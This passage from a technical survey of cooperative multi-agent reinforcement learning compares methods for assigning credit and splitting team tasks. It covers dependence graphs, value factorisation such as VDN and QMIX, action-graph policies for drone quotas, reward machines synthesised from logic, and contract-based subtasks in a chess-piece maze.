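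∇ⱼJ = ∇ⱼJ¹ + ∇ⱼJ² + … + ∇ⱼJᴺ.

If agent j learns only from its own reward, it keeps the term ∇ⱼJʲ and treats the others as 0. Those other terms are the effects of its behaviour on its teammates' rewards.

In the repairs task, let x be the probability that agent 3 leaves the area after finishing. Suppose agent 3 always reaches the yellow station first, and agent 2 reaches the red one in 90% of the runs in which agent 3 leaves and in none of the others. Then J³ = 1 and J² = 0.9x, so raising x increases J² at a rate of 0.9 but doesn't change J³. Training agent 3 only on its own reward therefore gives it no incentive to leave. LOTaD's team reward does give it one. If that reward is 0.1, its expected value is 0.09x, which rises at a rate of 0.09, a tenth of the rate for J².

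A sum of rewards differs slightly from a reward machine's objective, which gives a reward only if every subtask is complete. A team could raise the sum by making one subtask more reliable and another, equally necessary one less reliable. In this example, though, leaving is better under both objectives.

Giving every agent the full sum restores all the terms but adds noise. If the rewards of 20 agents vary independently and by the same amount, their sum has 20 times the variance of a single agent's reward, which brings back the credit assignment problem.

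### Keeping only the rewards an agent can affect

Le and Ta's method counts a teammate's reward toward an agent's action only from the moment the action could have affected that reward. It uses a *dependence graph*, which has a link from agent j to agent i at a given step if agent j's state or action can influence agent i's next state. The links can change from step to step as the agents move. Influence can also pass through several agents. If agent 1 affects agent 2 at one step and agent 2 affects agent 3 at the next, agent 1's action can affect agent 3 after two steps.

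The *meeting time* T is the number of steps before an action by agent j can first affect agent i. Le and Ta proved that

∇ⱼJⁱ = 1/(1 − γ) × E[∇ log πⱼ(a | s) × (γᵀ r_T + γᵀ⁺¹ r_{T+1} + …)].

Here πⱼ(a | s) is the probability that agent j takes action a in its local state s, r_T is agent i's reward T steps later, and E is the average over the situations the team encounters. The first factor inside the brackets gives the change that makes the action more likely, and the second is the reward credited to it. The standard formula also counts agent i's rewards before T. Agent j's action cannot have affected those rewards, so leaving them out removes noise without changing the gradient on average.

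If agent 2 will reach the edge of the hazardous area in five steps, an action agent 3 takes now can first affect agent 2's position at step 6. Agent 3's gradient therefore includes agent 2's rewards from step 6 onwards, among them the reward for reaching the red station. If agent 1 has left headquarters and never comes near the area again, agent 3's actions cannot affect it, so agent 3's gradient excludes agent 1's rewards.

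The method reduces to training each agent on its own reward when no agents interact, and is close to training on the full sum when all of them interact constantly. Le and Ta also derived upper bounds on the number of samples that training needs. For ten agents that never interact, the bound is a tenth of the bound for standard training on the sum, but there is no such reduction for ten agents that all affect each other at once.

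### Learning the graph

The designer may not know which agents affect each other. An unnecessary link only adds some noise, but a missing one can remove a reward that the agent affected. Le and Ta estimate the links by training two neural networks to predict agent j's action. The first uses only agent j's current state, while the second also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If the second network predicts much better, the action probably affected agent i. The method adds a link when the second network's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, is less than 90% of the first's.

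Le and Ta tested learned graphs on level-based foraging, in which agents on a grid collect food. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents can collect a piece only if their combined level is high enough. They used three standard scenarios and three in which food always required at least two agents but only the highest-level agent got the reward. In those last three, a weaker agent gains nothing by helping, much like agent 3 once it has finished its repair.

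They combined the method with two common learning algorithms. IPPO estimates future reward from each agent's own observations, while MAPPO uses information about the whole team during training. The table shows the average reward over the middle half of the runs, which limits the effect of outliers.

| Algorithm | Own reward | Sum of rewards | Learned dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
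| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Training each agent on its own rewards worked better than training on the summed rewards in the standard scenarios, but it failed in two of the three scenarios where only the strongest agent was rewarded. The dependence graph did well in both kinds of scenario. With MAPPO, the learned graph worked almost as well as one Le and Ta built by hand, which linked each agent to at most two others within two steps of it.

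In a separate navigation task with a known graph, the method's advantage over training on the sum of rewards grew with the number of agents. But in simulated battles, learned graphs brought no overall improvement, and in most scenarios the results were about the same as with the sum.

Unlike LOTaD, this method needs no extra communication after training, because only the learning algorithm uses the graph. The method gives an agent a reason to help, but no new information about when help is needed. The reason alone would be enough in the repairs task if agents learned to leave the area whenever they finished. If leaving had a downside, agent 3 would also have to know whether agent 2 still needed to get in.

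Le and Ta did not test the repairs task, and their method for learning the graph might miss the blocking. They warn that it can fail when agents affect each other more through their states than through their actions. Agent 3 blocks the area just by being in it. Once the second network has agent 3's position as an input, knowing that agent 2 failed to enter adds almost no information about what agent 3 did at that step. The method could then leave out the link between the two agents, which gives agent 3 its only reason to leave.

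## Exactly two of five drones: the limits of learned local values

In the repairs task, someone had to write the team objective as a reward machine before it could be split. Value factorisation, another family of methods, needs only the team's reward, so nobody has to write subtasks. A learning algorithm estimates how much reward the team will collect by combining one value per agent, and each agent acts on its own value.

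### One value per agent

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, used the simplest combination, a sum:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N.

Q_tot, the estimated value of a joint action, is the sum of the agents' Qᵢ values, each of which depends only on what agent i has observed and the action it takes. Training compares this sum with the reward the team receives and adjusts all the terms to reduce the error. Suppose the opener's values are 3 for turning the key and 1 for standing still, and the walker's are 4 for waiting and 2 for pushing. The best joint action is worth 7, and the robots find it without communicating because each takes its own highest-valued action.

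Sunehag and colleagues developed the method, known as VDN, to address a credit assignment problem they call the "lazy agent", in which one agent learns to do little because a teammate already earns the reward. VDN did better than both centralized and fully separate learning, particularly when agents shared network weights and received information about their roles.

Acting separately works here because each agent's best local action is part of the best joint action. This condition is called *individual-global-max*. A sum of local values always meets it, but many tasks have values that no sum can represent. Suppose two robots earn 1 for lifting a crate together and 0 otherwise. The second robot's effort adds 1 if the first robot also lifts and 0 if it doesn't, but in a sum it would add the same amount in both cases.

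QMIX, introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the local values. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, a second network sets the mixing weights from the full state during training and never makes them negative. Q_tot therefore never falls when one agent's local value rises, a property called monotonicity. Such a mixer can represent the crate, for example by multiplying local values of 0 and 1. It still meets the condition, because raising every local value to its maximum cannot lower Q_tot.

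### A game in which the best action looks worst

A standard test for these methods is a one-step game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The table shows the team's reward for each joint action and, in brackets, the closest estimate a sum of local values can give if the agents try all nine combinations equally often.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 (−6.2) | −12 (−4.9) | −12 (−4.9) |
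| Agent 1: B | −12 (−4.9) | 0 (−3.6) | 0 (−3.6) |
| Agent 1: C | −12 (−4.9) | 0 (−3.6) | 0 (−3.6) |

The agents should both choose A. But if agent 2 picks at random, A earns agent 1 an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while B and C each earn (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. The same holds for agent 2, so both agents learn to avoid A. The sum of their learned values is therefore lowest when both choose A, even though this is the best of the nine joint actions.

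Further practice makes this worse. If agent 2 chooses A with probability q, then A is worth 20q − 12 to agent 1 and B is worth −12q, so A is better only when q is above 0.375. For a teammate choosing at random, q is 0.333, just below that threshold. Once each agent starts to avoid A, q falls and the other agent has even less reason to try it.

A monotonic mixer cannot represent this table either. If agent 1's local value for A is higher than for B, switching from B to A must never lower the team's value, but it does when agent 2 plays B. If the local value for A is lower or equal, the same switch must never raise the team's value, but it does when agent 2 plays A. QMIX fails here because it guarantees the individual-global-max condition through monotonicity, which is a stricter rule than the condition itself. Local values that put A first for both agents would satisfy the condition.

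Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, removed that rule and let the mixer take any form. They tested it on a version of the game in which the best joint action pays 12 instead of 8. QMIX gave action A a local value of about −5 and the other actions about 0, and it estimated the best joint action's payoff at −12, so its agents would choose actions that pay 0. The unconstrained mixer gave action A a local value of about 8 for one agent and 7 for the other, gave the other actions about −4, and recovered all nine payoffs.

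It isn't obvious why this should work, because an unconstrained mixer can fit the payoffs perfectly with local values that point to the wrong actions. Hu and colleagues argue that the way agents explore rules this out. In their analysis, learning drifts away from such fits when agents mostly take the actions they currently value most, whereas uniformly random exploration favours no perfect fit over another.

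However, their proof assumes that from any inferior joint action, one agent can raise the payoff by switching to its part of the best joint action. That is false in this game, because if both agents play B, one agent's switch to A lowers the payoff from 0 to −12. The success in the game is therefore an experimental result that the proof doesn't explain.

Removing the constraint also makes one step in training unreliable. Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest team value available at the next step. With a monotonic mixer, that value can be found by choosing each agent's own best action, but without one, those choices may not give the highest team value. Hu and colleagues instead used the value of the joint action the agents took next, and added a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

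With both changes, the method beat QMIX and two more flexible factorisation methods on three battle maps from the video game StarCraft II and three simulated football tasks. Without them, it did very badly on one of the hardest maps. The full method did no better than QMIX on two other maps. The monotonic rule is evidently a useful simplification in many tasks, even though it excludes some good solutions.

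### A quota for drones

Better value estimates may still not be enough if the agents must choose their actions separately. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, illustrate this with five drones, exactly two of which must climb to a high altitude to relay messages. If each drone ascends independently with probability p, the chance that exactly two do so is

10 × p² × (1 − p)³,

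where 10 is the number of possible pairs. The best choice is p = 0.4, which gives 10 × 0.16 × 0.216 = 0.3456. Too few drones ascend in about 34% of attempts and too many in about 32%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that independent policies cannot enforce such a quota, however the drones are trained.

This conclusion is too strong, because a designer can tell drones 1 and 2 always to ascend and the others always to stay down. The five policies are still independent, and the team meets the quota every time. In reward-machine terms, this is a successful split without shared events. Each drone can check its own altitude, and if all five complete their subtasks, the team succeeds. The figure of 34.6% applies only if every drone has the same probability of ascending.

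The same point comes up in Gupta and colleagues' proof. They start with a game in which two agents must choose the same action, and note that fixed choices solve it. To create a gap, they add a hidden state that determines which action is right. The agents can then score at most 0.5, while a policy that is told the state scores 1. Messages between the agents couldn't close that gap, because neither of them observes the state.

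### When separate choices do fail

The limit holds for drones that run the same policy and observe the same things. Sharing one policy is common because it speeds up training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the smallest case, the XOR game, in which two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. With a shared policy, each agent chooses the first action with the same probability α, so they earn 2α(1 − α) on average, which is at most 0.5. With separate policies, ordinary policy-gradient learning can reach 1.

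The loss can grow quickly with the size of the team. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which the first half of the team must all choose one action and the second half must all choose the other. With n agents, a shared policy earns at most 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, which is about 0.2% for ten agents.

Value factorisation has a related problem in the XOR game, even when each agent has its own network. Two joint actions are equally good, "first, second" and "second, first". If agent 1 values its first action more highly, the individual-global-max condition ranks the second solution lower. If both agents value their two actions equally, all four joint actions get the same value. Fu and colleagues proved that no method bound by the condition can represent the payoffs. The same argument applies to the drone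 quota, where ten pairs are equally good. Agents might still settle on a good pair, but their value estimates will be wrong.

Bhustali and colleagues found similar limits when two agents choose whether to repair their components and one working component is enough. A repair is then worth paying for only if the other agent doesn't make one. This may partly explain why their decentralised policies lost more in redundant systems.

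One way to make identical agents behave differently is to include each agent's identity in its observation. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that one shared network can then learn a different role for each agent. Drones with serial numbers could therefore share a policy and still learn that numbers 1 and 2 ascend.

Drones without identities can use random numbers instead. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes a method in which every agent draws a random number at each step and broadcasts it. The numbers rank the agents, and each agent ignores lower-ranked teammates when it chooses an action. This method succeeded every time in the XOR game, where QMIX and several other methods with shared policies scored 0 when both agents took their highest-valued action and 0.5 when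 they chose at random. To meet the drone quota, the two drones with the highest numbers could ascend.

Such a rule can be hard to learn. When Patil and colleagues extended the XOR game to five agents that all had to choose different actions, training failed. Random play succeeds in only 3.8% of attempts (5!/5⁵), so the agents rarely receive a reward. In a foraging task, the method did no better than the same network without the ranking, because the agents' different locations and observations were enough to distinguish them.

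Fixed roles also fail when the right pair changes and no single drone can tell which pair it is. Suppose the two drones with the fullest batteries must ascend, and each drone knows only its own charge. If drones 1 and 2 always go up, exactly two drones ascend every time, but they are the right two in only 10% of attempts. Each drone could instead ascend when its own charge is above 0.6. If charges are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each drone then ascends with probability 0.4. Whenever exactly two go up, they are the right two, but that happens only 34.6% of the time. To do much better, the drones have to exchange information.

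### Passing messages between possible actions

The remedy that Gupta and colleagues propose, an *action-graph policy*, is a way of learning that exchange. It works as follows:

1. The method creates a node for every action that each drone could take. Five drones that can ascend or stay make ten nodes.
2. A shared network turns each drone's observation and possible action into a list of numbers for that node.
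3. The nodes exchange these numbers through layers of attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight each node should give to every other.
4. Each drone averages the results for its own nodes. This summary is its *coordination context*.
5. All drones choose their actions at the same time, each from its own observation and its context.

No drone sees what another has chosen, but the contexts depend on every drone's observation, so the drones must communicate before each decision. The number of node pairs also grows with the square of the team's size. Ten nodes make 100 pairs, while 100 drones with five actions each make 500 nodes and 250,000 pairs.

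Gupta and colleagues tested a different game from their opening example. Six drones each receive a private signal between 0 and 1, such as a battery level, and the team succeeds only if the two drones with the highest signals ascend and the other four do not. If each drone ascends independently with probability 1/3, exactly two ascend 32.9% of the time. The table shows how often the teams succeeded after training, averaged over five runs.

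| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| QMIX, the lowest of the comparison methods | 23.2% |
| Equal, independent chances of ascending (calculated) | 32.9% |
| Deep coordination graphs, the highest of the comparison methods | 45.0% |
| Action-graph policy | 95.7% |

When the task added a penalty for two drones with similar signals both ascending, action-graph policies still succeeded about 96% of the time, while the other methods did worse than before. Action-graph policies also earned the highest final reward in six standard simulations involving moving, signalling and chasing.

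The drone result is strong evidence that communication helps in this game, but weaker evidence that a graph of actions is the right way to provide it. If every drone broadcast its signal, each could check whether it was among the top two, and the team would succeed every time. When Gupta and colleagues removed the links between drones, success fell to the level of the comparison methods. But this also removed the drones' only access to each other's signals, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the links between actions and how much from losing communication. Communication may also explain the 45% for deep coordination graphs, which Gupta and colleagues describe as allowing messages during execution, though they attribute the result to chance and side effects of training.

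The method might not meet the original quota. All drones use the same networks, so five drones with identical observations and no identities would compute identical contexts. If each then took its highest-valued action, either all five would ascend or none would. In the tested game, private signals prevent this by making the drones different from each other.

### Learning which subtask to take

Other methods keep the learned values but add a layer that gives agents changing roles. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call these roles subtasks in *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition*, but they use the word differently. In their method, CD3T, a subtask is a group of similar actions and a policy for choosing among them. It has no goal or test of success of its own, and the only reward comes from the team objective.

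CD3T forms the groups early in training. For the first 50,000 steps, it trains a diffusion model, a type of generative model that learns to remove noise from data, to produce a numerical description of each action. It also trains these descriptions to predict the agent's next observation and the team's reward. A standard clustering algorithm then uses the descriptions to sort the actions into three groups, which stay fixed for the rest of training. On a map with enemies to the north-east, for example, moving north and moving east had similar descriptions because both brought an agent closer to the enemies.

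Every five steps, a *selector* gives each agent one of the three subtasks, based on what that agent has observed and done. Until the next choice, the agent uses only the actions in that subtask's group. Agents with the same subtask share its policy. During training, CD3T combines the agents' values with a monotonic mixer, once for choosing subtasks and once for choosing actions. CD3T should therefore have the same difficulty as QMIX when an action is good only if a teammate makes the matching choice, although Zhu and colleagues did not test it on the three-action game.

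One StarCraft battle shows what the changing roles can achieve. Six units controlled by agents faced 24 enemies. By step 7, the selector had given agent 1 a subtask that took it north, and it drew nearly half the enemies away. The other five moved east to prepare an attack. By step 22, agent 1 had switched to fighting, and it fought until the enemies killed it. Two teammates were alternately retreating and striking, and the other three were concentrating their attacks. Later, agent 2 became the decoy, and the team won.

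A subtask that rewarded agent 1 for surviving would have discouraged this plan. The other five agents depended on the decoy, but their subtasks didn't include that dependency. Each selector choice uses only one agent's history, so the agents had to learn from experience which combinations of roles work. If the decoy died too soon, no rule would make the others change their plan.

Zhu and colleagues compared CD3T with nine other methods, using five random seeds. It had the highest or nearly the highest win rate on all eight StarCraft maps, with the clearest advantage on the hardest. It also did better on three maps from a newer version of the benchmark with random starting positions, and was slightly ahead on two foraging tasks. Replacing the diffusion model with a simple network lowered the win rate on all three maps they tested. Using more subtasks helped, at least up to five, although their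 listed settings use three.

The comparison was less fair to ACORM, which normally regroups its agents' roles at every step. Zhu and colleagues let it regroup them only once, to save computation and match CD3T, and its performance collapsed on nearly all the original maps. Fixed groups of actions may be enough for CD3T because its selector can still give an agent a new subtask every five steps.

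## Rendezvous and pursuit: deriving the subtasks from a logical specification

Unlike learned values and roles, reward machines come with a proof that the subtasks together achieve the team objective, provided that someone has first drawn the team's automaton correctly. Varricchione and colleagues use a program to construct the automaton. Their method takes a simplified model of the environment and a goal written in logic, and searches for a joint strategy that achieves the goal. It then derives the team's reward machine and each agent's subtask from that strategy.

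### From a goal to a strategy

The simplified model's states record only which facts are true, and its actions are whole jobs, such as pressing the yellow button. It leaves out positions and single steps. It also lists the facts each agent can observe. The model of the buttons task has five states: nothing pressed, yellow pressed, yellow and green pressed, all three pressed, and all three pressed with agent 1 at the goal. An agent can always do nothing, and in some states it can also do a job.

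The goal is a formula in a fragment of *alternating-time temporal logic*, a language for stating what a group of agents can bring about. The fragment has three kinds of goal, all for the whole team:

- make something true in the next step;
- keep something true forever;
- eventually make one thing true, while keeping another true until then.

The buttons goal is of the third kind, with no condition that must hold along the way. The fragment cannot express recurring goals, such as visiting a site repeatedly.

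A *model checker*, a program that tests whether a formula holds in a model, then searches for a strategy that achieves the goal. A strategy gives each agent one action for every state of the model.

### Acting alike in situations that look alike

Some strategies would achieve the goal in theory but require knowledge that the agents don't have. In the generator task, agent 1 could unlock the door first, and agent 2 could then wait if the pipe was still leaking and start the generator if it wasn't, but agent 2 cannot observe the pipe. Varricchione and colleagues therefore accept only *uniform* strategies, in which an agent chooses the same action in all states it cannot tell apart.

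Under a uniform strategy, agent 2 must either start the generator whenever the door is open or never start it. The power stays off if it never does, so agent 1 has to fix the pipe before unlocking the door and letting agent 2 start the generator. The search would thus find the same order a designer could have written into agent 1's subtask by hand. Projection, by contrast, starts from an automaton that may not account for what the agents can observe, and the bisimilarity check detects the fault afterwards.

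Sometimes no uniform strategy exists. In the two-event task, where *b* must follow *a* and agent 2 does not observe *a*, agent 2 can only do *b* at the start or never. The model checker would report that the goal cannot be achieved, and the method would produce no machines.

In the buttons task, agent 3 doesn't observe the yellow button, so it must act the same way before and after agent 1 presses it. This doesn't hinder the team, because agent 3 has to wait in both cases. The agents have five yes-or-no choices: whether agent 1 presses yellow and later goes to the goal, whether agent 2 presses green and later red, and whether agent 3 presses red. These choices give 2⁵ = 32 uniform strategies, and the team reaches the goal only when all five answers are yes. MCMAS, the model checker used in these experiments, tries such strategies in turn and stops at the first that works.

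### Why the subtasks need no separate check

Following the strategy from the initial state gives a sequence of states and joint actions, called a *witness*. To turn it into the team's reward machine, the method replaces each action with the events it causes and adds an error state for broken safety conditions. An agent's own machine merges the states of the witness that the agent cannot tell apart. For the five-state buttons model, leaving out the error states, the result is:

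| Team's state | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing pressed | {0} | {0} | {0, 1} |
| 1: yellow pressed | {1, 2} | {1} | {0, 1} |
| 2: yellow and green pressed | {1, 2} | {2} | {2} |
| 3: all three pressed | {3} | {3, 4} | {3, 4} |
| 4: agent 1 at the goal | {4} | {3, 4} | {3, 4} |

Neary and colleagues' machine has eight stages because it also tracks which agents step on and off the red button. This model treats pressing the red button as one joint action.

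In every row, the three local states have exactly one team state in common. Together, the agents' local states always determine the team's state, because no two states of the model have the same facts and every fact is observed by at least one agent. Varricchione and colleagues used this to prove that the combined local machines give the same reward as the team's machine at every step, so a designer doesn't need to test for bisimilarity.

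The proof covers only event sequences that the chosen strategy can produce, whereas the theorem of Neary and colleagues covers every sequence. If the strategy for the generator task is to fix the pipe, then unlock the door, then start the generator, the synthesised machine has no path for unlocking the door first. On a grid without the ramp, a team could unlock the door first and still restore power safely, but its machine would not register the success.

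The guarantee also depends on the simplified model. Varricchione and colleagues require a *safe abstraction*, meaning that each step in the model has some joint policy that can carry it out in the real environment. This requirement doesn't rule out the blocking in the repairs task. The model counts as safe because agent 2 can always reach the red station if agent 3 moves aside, but agent 3 still has no reason to move when it trains alone.

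Agent 2 would also learn little about blocking from its own practice. The method defines each agent's practice environment by averaging over everything its teammates could be doing, so agent 2 would find the hazardous area occupied at random in some fraction of its attempts and would learn to keep trying. Trying again would not help if a real teammate had finished and stayed in the area.

Varricchione and colleagues derive the same bounds on the team's success as Neary and colleagues, and conclude from both results that training agents separately or together makes no difference to the chance of success. The bounds don't support this conclusion, because they are calculated from success rates that may well depend on how the agents trained.

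### Twenty-five agents and two pursuers

In the buttons task and the ten-agent rendezvous, agents trained with DQPRM learned about as fast with synthesised machines as with hand-made ones. Varricchione and colleagues then ran the rendezvous with 25 agents, who learned to finish in about as many steps as the ten agents had, but MCMAS took 23 hours to generate the strategy.

The number of possible strategies is probably the reason. If each agent has only two yes-or-no choices, it has four strategies, so ten agents have 4¹⁰ joint strategies, about a million, and 25 agents have 4²⁵, about 10¹⁵. The model checker can stop early, but it still has to handle a model that grows with every agent. Training the agents separately avoids this growth during learning, but it still occurs during synthesis, which comes first.

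The hardest test was a pursuit task in a continuous space, where tables of values are impossible and the agents learned with neural networks. Two pursuers steer and change speed, while three evaders each move at a fixed speed. A pursuer captures an evader by touching it, and its sensors reach every evader from anywhere. There were two versions:

- In the simple one, agent 1 captures the first evader, then agent 2 captures the second, and then both must touch the third at the same time.
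- In the complex one, the agents capture one evader each, swap targets and capture again, and then touch the remaining evader together.

Each pursuer trained alone for 10 million steps with its own machine. For comparison, a pair trained centrally for 20 million steps, the same amount of practice per agent. The central pair never completed either version during training. The agents with synthesised machines learned both, but their test results varied, with quartiles about 500 steps from the median in the simple version and about 1,000 in the complex one. Varricchione and colleagues attribute this variation to the randomness of the environment.

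The central pair's failure does not by itself show that splitting the goal helps, because the pair also had no machine to track which captures it had already made. It only received the same rewards as the team's machine would give. Varricchione and colleagues did not report results for a central learner with the team's machine, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the split and how much from tracking past captures.

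### The cost of committing to one strategy

A witness contains one way of doing the task, which may not be the best. Varricchione and colleagues illustrate this with a single robot that has to bring coffee and mail to an office without breaking any decorations. The synthesised machine requires the mail before the coffee, whereas the machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote by hand accepts either order.

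With ordinary Q-learning, the robot learned faster using the synthesised machine, which leaves fewer possibilities to explore. The hand-made machine led to faster learning when the algorithm also updated the values for the machine's other states after each step. Varricchione and colleagues think this is because each step then produces four updates instead of three. The hand-made machine also allows a better final policy if collecting the coffee first makes the trip shorter.

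*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, measured this trade-off on larger maps. The group built a single-agent reward machine from all the plans for a goal instead of from a single plan. In one task, the agent needs gold or a gem. It can reach the gold over an iron bridge or a rope bridge, and it needs an axe for the gem. On one map, the agent with the permissive machine chose the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent restricted to the rope bridge took 63 steps, and one restricted to the iron bridge could not finish after ten million training steps.

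The paper proves that the best policy under the permissive machine is never worse than the best policy under a single plan, since every policy that follows the plan remains available. In all three tasks, the agent eventually earned more reward with the permissive machine but took longer to learn, as in the office with ordinary Q-learning. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions.

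In a team, the agents may also choose conflicting strategies. Suppose two robots must fetch coffee and mail, and either robot may fetch either item. If each robot's machine accepts both arrangements, both robots may go for the coffee. Committing to one strategy settles in advance which robot fetches which item, as fixed roles do for the drones. Varricchione and colleagues note that a machine with several strategies would require the agents to agree on one, for example by communicating. LOTaD, which chooses among candidate splits by trial, is one way to reach such an agreement during training.

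### Learning the machines from experience

If a designer cannot supply even a simplified model, the agents could learn their reward machines from experience. Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo (2024) took this approach in *Learning reward machines in cooperative multi-agent tasks*, first presented at a workshop in 2023. Each agent separately learns the machine for its own subtask and then uses it to guide its policy.

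An agent can only learn a machine over events it observes, though. In the generator task, agent 2 would record the same events in successful and failed runs. The designer could learn from experience that agent 2's event set is missing something, but that experience could not supply the missing event.

Learning also becomes slow as machines grow. A common approach gives a logic program a set of candidate rules and has it find a selection that fits all the recorded runs. Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, give the number of candidate rules for transitions as

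(U − 2) × (U − 1) × k × 2P,

where U is the number of states, P the number of events and k the largest number of alternative transitions between two states. With eight states, eight events and k = 1, there are 672 candidates, and with 16 states there are 3,360. Their remedy is to allow conditions with "all" and "some". An ordinary machine for "visit all yellow checkpoints" needs a state for every set of checkpoints already visited, so four checkpoints take 2⁴ = 16 states. The new machines need a single transition. The system learned machines for tasks on which the ordinary approach failed. It has several agents, but they share the work of learning the policies for one machine and do not divide a team goal.

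### Hierarchies and reusable subtasks

Projection saves little when every agent depends on nearly every event. Zheng and Yu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines*, use a task in which three agents must get through a door that opens only while two of four buttons are held down. Two agents hold buttons while the third goes through. The third then holds a button on the far side to let another agent follow, and so on. There are four such sequences and six ways to assign the three agents to the roles, so the team's machine has 24 paths across 32 states.

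Zheng and Yu instead arrange the task in three levels, with the team objective at the top, the four recipes below it, and single jobs such as holding a button at the bottom. Each level has its own small machines. A policy at an upper level assigns jobs to agents, and the agents' local policies carry them out. This method learned the task, while DQPRM and two other methods never found a workable policy. DQPRM has particular trouble here because its guarantee allows each agent only one event per step, and in this task several things happen at once.

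The hierarchy has two drawbacks. Its upper levels assign jobs to whole groups, so they need information about every agent's progress. Someone also still has to write the hierarchy by hand, which Zheng and Yu acknowledge takes a great deal of prior knowledge.

*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) returns to logical specifications but avoids the large team automaton. Its language adds operators for dependencies that cause trouble in teams. "G Req P" means that P must happen before the first G, as in the rule about the pipe and the generator. "Sync" requires at least a given number of agents to meet a condition at the same moment. A version of the drone quota would require Sync for two drones at high altitude and forbid it for three.

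Each agent's own task and each dependency becomes a set of possible sequences of subtasks, such as reaching one place while avoiding another. A central planner builds a joint plan by repeatedly picking a partial plan at random and trying to extend it with subtasks that don't conflict. Guo and colleagues proved that any complete plan it returns satisfies the specification, and that if a plan exists, the chance of finding one approaches 1 as the search continues. The proof doesn't cover whether the learned local policies can carry out the plan.

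The agents train on the small subtasks beforehand, so a team can take on a new specification without further training. In navigation tasks, the method did substantially better than existing ones on specifications the agents had not seen in training, and it still performed well as the number of agents grew.

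## The chess-piece maze: subtasks written as contracts

DQPRM assigns each subtask to a particular agent before training starts. That is risky when the agents' abilities differ and nobody has measured them. Klukas and Neary write each subtask as a *contract*, which states what an agent may assume and what it must guarantee but doesn't specify which agent takes it on.

The running example, Chess-Maze, is a grid of 16 by 21 cells with walls, lava, coloured pressure plates and gates. A king moves one cell at a time, a rook moves along clear rows and columns, and a knight jumps as it does in chess, which can carry it over walls. A gate opens when an agent presses the plate that matches the gate's colour. A gate with several colours stays open only while agents hold down all its plates at once. The team succeeds when the king reaches a throne, by either an upper or a lower route. Lava disables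 any agent that enters it, and each move has a 20% chance of turning into a random move to a neighbouring cell.

### One plate, two agents

On the upper route, the team needs the yellow plate twice. The knight presses it first to open the yellow gate. At that point the red gate is still closed, and only the knight can get over the walls to the plate. Later, the rook has to hold down the yellow plate while the knight holds down the blue one to open the last gate before the throne.

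Klukas and Neary distinguish between *realising* an event, which means bringing it about, and *observing* it, which means only learning that it has happened. The knight realises the first yellow press and the rook realises the second. The king realises neither, but it must observe the last gate opening to know when to go to the throne.

Local event sets don't record that the knight should press the yellow plate the first time and the rook the second. Under the projection used by Neary and colleagues, an agent's set includes the yellow press for the whole task or not at all. The rook needs the event for the second press, so its machine must also register the first, which has nothing to do with its work. The knight needs the event for the first press, so it must also help to confirm the second.

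### Three states for every occurrence

Klukas and Neary solve this by labelling each event with the stage at which it occurs. In a simplified maze, for example, the team can press yellow, red, yellow and blue in that order, or press blue first and take a shorter route. T stands for the king's arrival at the throne.

| Stage | Events that change the stage |
|---|---|
| 0 | Y leads to 1, B leads to 5 |
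| 1 | R leads to 2 |
| 2 | Y leads to 3 |
| 3 | B leads to 4 |
| 4 | T leads to 6 |
| 5 | T leads to 6 |
| 6 | None |

The two yellow presses become separate *indexed events*, Y₀ and Y₂. The others are B₀, R₁, B₃, T₄ and T₅. Each indexed event now belongs to exactly one transition, and each gets its own automaton with three states:

- *armed*, when the team may still need the event later;
- *active*, when the team is at the stage where the event can occur;
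- *resolved*, when the team can no longer need it.

The automaton for Y₂ is armed at stages 0 and 1, active at stage 2 and resolved from stage 3 on. It reads only Y₂ and the events that change its state. R₁ makes it active, and B₀ resolves it because the team has then chosen the other route. An agent responsible for Y₂ therefore must be told about the red plate and the choice of route, but not about the first yellow press.

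Klukas and Neary proved that the parallel composition of these small automata always reproduces the team's automaton, provided that:

- no stage has two possible next stages for the same event;
- the team can reach every stage from the start;
- exactly one stage has no way out, it counts as success, and the team can reach it from every other stage.

The match is an isomorphism, which pairs the reachable states of the two machines one to one and is stricter than bisimilarity. A designer who meets the conditions doesn't have to search for suitable event sets or check the result.

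The proof lists the states of all the small automata at each stage. At stage 2, Y₂ is active, B₃ and T₄ are armed, and the other four are resolved. No other stage gives the same list, because Y₂ is active only at stage 2. The final stage is the only one with no active automaton, so every list identifies its stage. An event can occur in the composition only when its own automaton is active, so the team must be at the right stage. Every automaton that reads the event then moves to its state for the next stage, and the rest are already in theirs. The composition therefore takes exactly the same steps as the team's automaton. In this example, it reaches only seven of the 3⁷ = 2,187 possible combinations.

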